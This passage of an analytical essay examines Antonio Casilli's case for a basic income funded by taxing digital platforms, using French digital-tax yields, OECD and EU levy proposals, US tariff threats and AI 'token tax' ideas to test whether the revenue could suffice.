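Besides the income, Casilli wants platform workers to have the rights of employees. This partly answers Friot's allies, because Uber could not use the income to escape its duties if the law still required it to provide a minimum wage and insurance. Publishers Weekly reports that he cites as a model a 2022 ruling in Brazil that ordered Ixia, a data-labeling company, to reclassify its "crowdworkers" as employees.

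Drivers and couriers have made more progress than micro-workers. Casilli told Ciccarelli in 2020 that France's highest civil court had found an Uber driver to be subordinate to the platform. He thinks couriers are ahead partly because people see them in the street and they can meet to organise. Micro-workers log on at home, often do not know who their client is, and may have signed strict confidentiality agreements.

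Their work also fits employment law poorly. In the 2018 chapter Casilli calls their reclassification complex, though he thinks the law could set a minimum hourly rate and recognise the strain of tasks such as moderating violent content. It is unclear who would employ someone who labels images for twelve anonymous clients in an afternoon. The Ixia ruling suggests that a court can hold the intermediary responsible, at least where one company organises the work. Ordinary Facebook users have no such employer to pursue, and the basic income would pay them more directly than Casilli's other remedies.

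Supply-chain law would reach companies that outsource the work. The European law that Casilli praises requires large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and act on them, though the EU postponed its application in 2025. Under such a law, a company that bought labelled images from a contractor in Madagascar would have to examine how the contractor treated its workers. This could improve working conditions before a transnational income is in place, and the company that benefited from the work would bear the cost directly.

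## How the platforms would be taxed, and how much that could raise

Casilli wants platforms to pay tax wherever their users live, which international tax rules make difficult. A country can normally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, which traditionally means premises and staff. A social network can have millions of users in a country, and sell advertisers access to them, without having premises or staff there.

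### Two reports on taxing data

A platform that opens a local office may still pay little tax there. As Collin and Colin explain in *Mission d'expertise sur la fiscalité de l'économie numérique* (2013), a report to the French finance ministry, digital companies can easily pay a related company in a tax haven for the use of intangible assets such as software. This leaves little profit in the country where the users are. Facebook's British company had revenue of £105 million in 2014 and paid £4,327 in corporation tax, according to *Data Financing for Global Good* (Lehdonvirta, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2016).

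Collin and Colin describe users as helpers whose "travail gratuit" (free labour) contributes to platforms' profits. They add that public spending on education, social protection and networks makes this labour possible, so the country where users live has a claim to some of the tax.

Collin and Colin proposed redefining permanent establishment so that a company would have one in any country where it did business using data from the regular and systematic tracking of people there. Facebook would then have a permanent establishment in France even if it closed its Paris office, and France could tax the share of profit that came from French users' data. France could not make this change alone, so they urged it to negotiate within the EU and at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that maintains the model for tax treaties.

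In the meantime, Collin and Colin wanted France to introduce a separate levy on the "prédateur-payeur" (predator pays) principle, modelled on "polluter pays". It would charge companies that track their users and keep the data to themselves, for example by making it hard for people to move their data to another service, but would not tax data collection as such. They also hoped the levy would strengthen France's position in the negotiations.

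The Rockefeller Foundation commissioned Lehdonvirta and colleagues to study a different question, whether a levy on the data economy could finance global development. They found several good reasons for one, including the free labour of internet users, but also found data very hard to tax. The quantity of data is a poor measure of its value, and market prices are no better, because companies sell only some of their data, often privately.

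In autumn 2026, French deputies nevertheless voted 11 to 10 to tax data by volume, at 5.5 cents per gigabyte sent to French internet users, according to Developpez.com's *l'Assemblée nationale adopte un amendement de taxe de 5,5 centimes par Go*. The measure is not final, and the government opposes it. A family that streams one 15-gigabyte film a week would generate about €43 a year in tax, while a like on Facebook uses almost no data. The levy would therefore fall heavily on Netflix, which relies on professional film-makers, and lightly on much of what Casilli calls digital labor.

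Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought a voluntary scheme might be the most feasible. A compulsory one would need an international body to calculate what each company owed, collect it and distribute it. They cautiously recommended further study. Lehdonvirta wrote in 2017 that there were "no easy solutions in sight".

Casilli cites both reports in the 2018 chapter. In Ciccarelli's interview *Workers are the Heart of the Algorithm*, he describes them as earlier arguments for recognising the data labour that passes through platforms. This is partly right, since both discuss users' free labour, but Collin and Colin wanted revenue to help France adapt to the digital economy, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues wanted it for development projects. Casilli added the basic income and a higher effective tax rate on services whose revenue depends mainly on their users' work.

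### Google's 30 million Italian users

Casilli gave Ciccarelli the example of Google, which he supposed had 30 million users in Italy. He thought Italy should tax it on the profits it made from their activities, however many offices or data centres it had there. He did not give a formula, but the simplest one would be:

tax = worldwide profit × Italy's share of users × tax rate

Suppose Google makes a profit of €100 billion, has 3 billion users and pays tax at 25%. These round numbers are only illustrative. Italy has 1% of the users, so it can tax €1 billion of the profit and collects €250 million. That is a little over €4 a year for each of its roughly 59 million residents. Even if Italy took the whole €1 billion, each resident would get only about €17.

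Counting users equally probably understates what Google earns in Italy, because advertisers pay more to reach people in rich countries. If the average Italian user brought in three times as much profit as the average user worldwide, Italy would collect €750 million, or about €13 per resident. Weighting users by the profit they bring in is closer to Casilli's words, but it would leave less for poorer countries.

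### What France's tax raises

France already has a digital services tax, which since 2019 has taken 3% of the revenue that large platforms earn from users in the country. According to an Assemblée nationale amendment, it covers targeted advertising, online marketplaces and other intermediaries, and the sale of user data. It applies only to companies with revenue of more than €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France.

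The tax raised about €700 million in 2024, according to another Assemblée nationale amendment. Deputies cite a forecast of €881 million for 2026 in a further amendment. This may be optimistic, because receipts fell by 2.5% in the first half of 2026, according to the French tax administration's *Les recettes fiscales collectées au 1er semestre 2026* (DGFiP, 2026).

A basic income of €100 a month for 68 million people would cost €81.6 billion a year. The table compares that cost with the revenue from the current tax and from two higher rates.

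| Tax on platforms' French revenue | Yield per year | Per resident per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, forecast for 2026 | €881 million | €1.08 |
| 15%, which deputies rejected in October 2026 | roughly €4–5 billion | €5–6 |
| 100%, if no company left | about €29 billion | €36 |
| Needed for the basic income | €81.6 billion | €100 |

The proposal to raise France's GAFAM tax from 3% to 15% had passed in committee. Erculisse (2026), in *La taxe GAFAM pourrait passer de 3 % à 15 %*, puts the total yield at nearly €4 billion, while Musset (2026), in *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés*, reports about €4 billion on top of existing revenue. Either amount would be too small to pay everyone in France even €21 a month, which is what French micro-workers earn on average from micro-work.

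The figure for 100% is based on the forecast of €881 million from a 3% tax, which implies about €29 billion in taxable revenue. France therefore could not fund €100 a month from this revenue at any tax rate.

A much broader tax might raise more. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite estimates that the data economy accounts for around 7% of output in rich countries. In France that would be roughly €210 billion, so the basic income would cost almost 40% of it. But that output includes the wages of people who work in the data economy, and much of it comes from companies that are not platforms, so it would be hard to describe such a tax as making Google and Facebook repay their users.

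### How much of the profit comes from users?

To apply Casilli's higher rate, governments would have to decide which services depend mainly on their users' work. Google uses people's clicks to improve its search engine, but the engine also needs engineers, data centres and the web pages it searches. When every contributor is indispensable, as with the photograph of friends, there is no obvious way to divide the profit among them.

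To estimate what a duty on shared knowledge might raise, Lehdonvirta and colleagues assumed that half the revenue of the twenty largest internet companies came from exploiting that knowledge. That is reasonable for a rough estimate, but companies would challenge a tax bill based on such a guess. They would have even more reason to if a service with 51% of its revenue attributable to users paid a higher rate than one with 49%.

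Governments could set the users' share by law and accept that it was somewhat arbitrary. A digital services tax avoids the need to set a share by taxing all revenue from certain activities, but it takes a larger part of the profit of less profitable companies. Suppose two platforms each have €100 million of taxable revenue in France, and one makes a profit of €40 million while the other makes €5 million. At a rate of 3%, both owe €3 million, which is 7.5% of the first platform's profit and 60% of the second's. Collin and Colin preferred a tax on profit, and this example supports their view.

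### Who would really pay?

Platforms can pass a tax on. Google Ads and some sellers on Amazon have already done so in France, according to *Taxe numérique européenne à 3%* (Guyot, 2026). If Google charges advertisers more, they may raise their own prices, and people who use Google would then pay part of a tax meant to compensate them.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite a study of Korean search advertising in which a 1% price rise reduced demand by about 0.23%. If French advertisers behave similarly, Google can pass much of the tax on to them without losing many sales. People on low incomes could still gain overall, because everyone would receive the same payment but people who spend more would pay more of the tax. But the money would then come partly from shoppers, which weakens Casilli's claim that the income would end the theft of users' wages.

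A profits tax should be harder to pass on to customers. If a company already charges the price that earns it the most profit, a tax that takes a quarter of that profit gives it no reason to change the price. This is another advantage of taxing profit as Collin and Colin proposed, although companies would still try to move their profits abroad.

### Tariffs and the talks on a common tax

Most of the companies that pay digital services taxes are American, and the US government has threatened to retaliate. On 15 June 2026, President Trump said France would face 100% tariffs on its wine and champagne unless it dropped its tax (Mack, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on French wines over digital services tax*, 2026). Eleven days later, he extended the threat to all goods from any country that taxes American companies this way. More than a dozen countries already have such taxes (Xinhua, *Trump vows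 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026).

Trump may find the threat hard to carry out. In February the Supreme Court struck down the country-by-country tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. But a government still has to weigh even a small chance of losing much of its trade with the United States against a tax that raises less than €1 billion. A tax large enough to fund a basic income would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

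An OECD agreement would reduce this risk. Pillar One of the talks would let countries tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals where their customers are, which is close to what Collin and Colin wanted. The French government has said it will abolish its own tax once there is an international deal, according to the tax website Legifiscal. Countries have agreed on Pillar Two, a minimum tax rate of 15%, but that does not let France tax Google in proportion to its French users. France still had its digital services tax in October 2026, which suggests that countries had not yet agreed on Pillar One.

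The EU is also considering a digital levy. António Costa, the president of the European Council, has proposed a rate of 3%, with support from France, according to The Irish Times' *EU digital levy would be bad for Ireland* (2026). The draft described in EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) would apply to companies with digital revenue of at least €50 million in the EU and total revenue above €750 million worldwide. Negotiators hope to discuss the legislation in 2027.

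Ireland has vowed to oppose the levy, which it calls "self-defeating", according to Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026). The Irish business association Ibec has warned the prime minister that the levy could provoke Trump, according to The Irish Times' *‘Severe risk’ proposed EU digital tax provokes Trump, business lobby warns Martin* (2026). If the levy passes, the money would go into the EU's budget for 2028–2034, partly so that national governments can contribute less. The tax would apply across borders, as Casilli's transnational income requires, but nobody would receive an income from it.

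### Countries that would raise little

National taxes would raise little in poor countries, where advertisers pay less to reach each user. Collin and Colin's argument about public spending still supports national taxes, because it gives each state a claim to the profits its residents help produce.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues' plan is closer to what Casilli's proposal needs, since the money would go to global development. Their largest estimate for the shared-knowledge duty was $4.25 billion a year, from a charge of 0.5% on a quarter of the world's spending on information technology. Shared equally, that would have given each person in the world less than 60 cents a year. France's rate of 3% would have given each person about $3.40 a year, roughly what the basic income trial in rural Kenya paid each adult every five days.

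Adjusting payments for the cost of living would give poor countries more of the money's purchasing power, but it would not enlarge the fund. Rich countries would have to give up much of the tax they collected while they are struggling to keep their existing taxes.

### Can the tax also restrain data collection?

Casilli wants the tax to restrain platforms as well as raise money. His November 2020 interview with the researcher Gabriele Giacomini is titled "To limit greed for data, we need a digital tax" (Giacomini (2020), *Per limitare l’avidità di dati serve una fiscalità del digitale*). This again raises the conflict between limiting data collection and relying on it to fund an income.

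The severity of the conflict depends on what the government taxes. Under the Italian formula, Google would owe the same amount on a given profit whether it recorded one search per user or a thousand. The formula could provide a fairly steady income but would do little to restrain data collection. A charge on each piece of data would discourage collection, but it would raise less money as platforms collected less data.

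Collin and Colin proposed a profits tax to raise revenue and, separately, the predator-pays levy to change how companies treat data. Casilli could use both and finance the basic income only from the profits tax. Rules that seriously limited targeted advertising might still reduce the profits being taxed.

### Taxing AI companies

Casilli told Ciccarelli that users' data trains AI, and that governments should tax the digital giants "on the basis of the data produced by the users of the platforms". So Google, for example, would owe Italy tax on its AI profits partly because Italians' searches had helped to train its AI. Casilli does not propose a tax on AI companies as such in either this interview or the 2018 chapter.

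This approach suits Google and Meta, which own both large platforms and AI models. It is less suited to a company that trains its models on text from across the web, because the people who wrote the text may never have used its products. Such a company could have no Italian users and still profit from what Italians had written. France's current tax covers targeted advertising, intermediary services and sales of user data, but not chatbot subscriptions.

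Some recent proposals would tax AI regardless of whose data trained it. In an interview with Axios in May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" on companies that sell AI. The government would take perhaps 3% of what they earn each time someone uses a model and redistribute it. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with AI or other machines.

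Both proposals respond mainly to the threat of job losses, which Casilli does not accept as the reason for a basic income. A token tax would be easier to administer than his, because nobody would have to work out how much of a model's value came from its users. It would also cover chatbot subscriptions. But for a 3% tax to fund €100 a month for everyone in France, AI companies would have to earn about €2.7 trillion a year there, nearly as much as the French economy produces.
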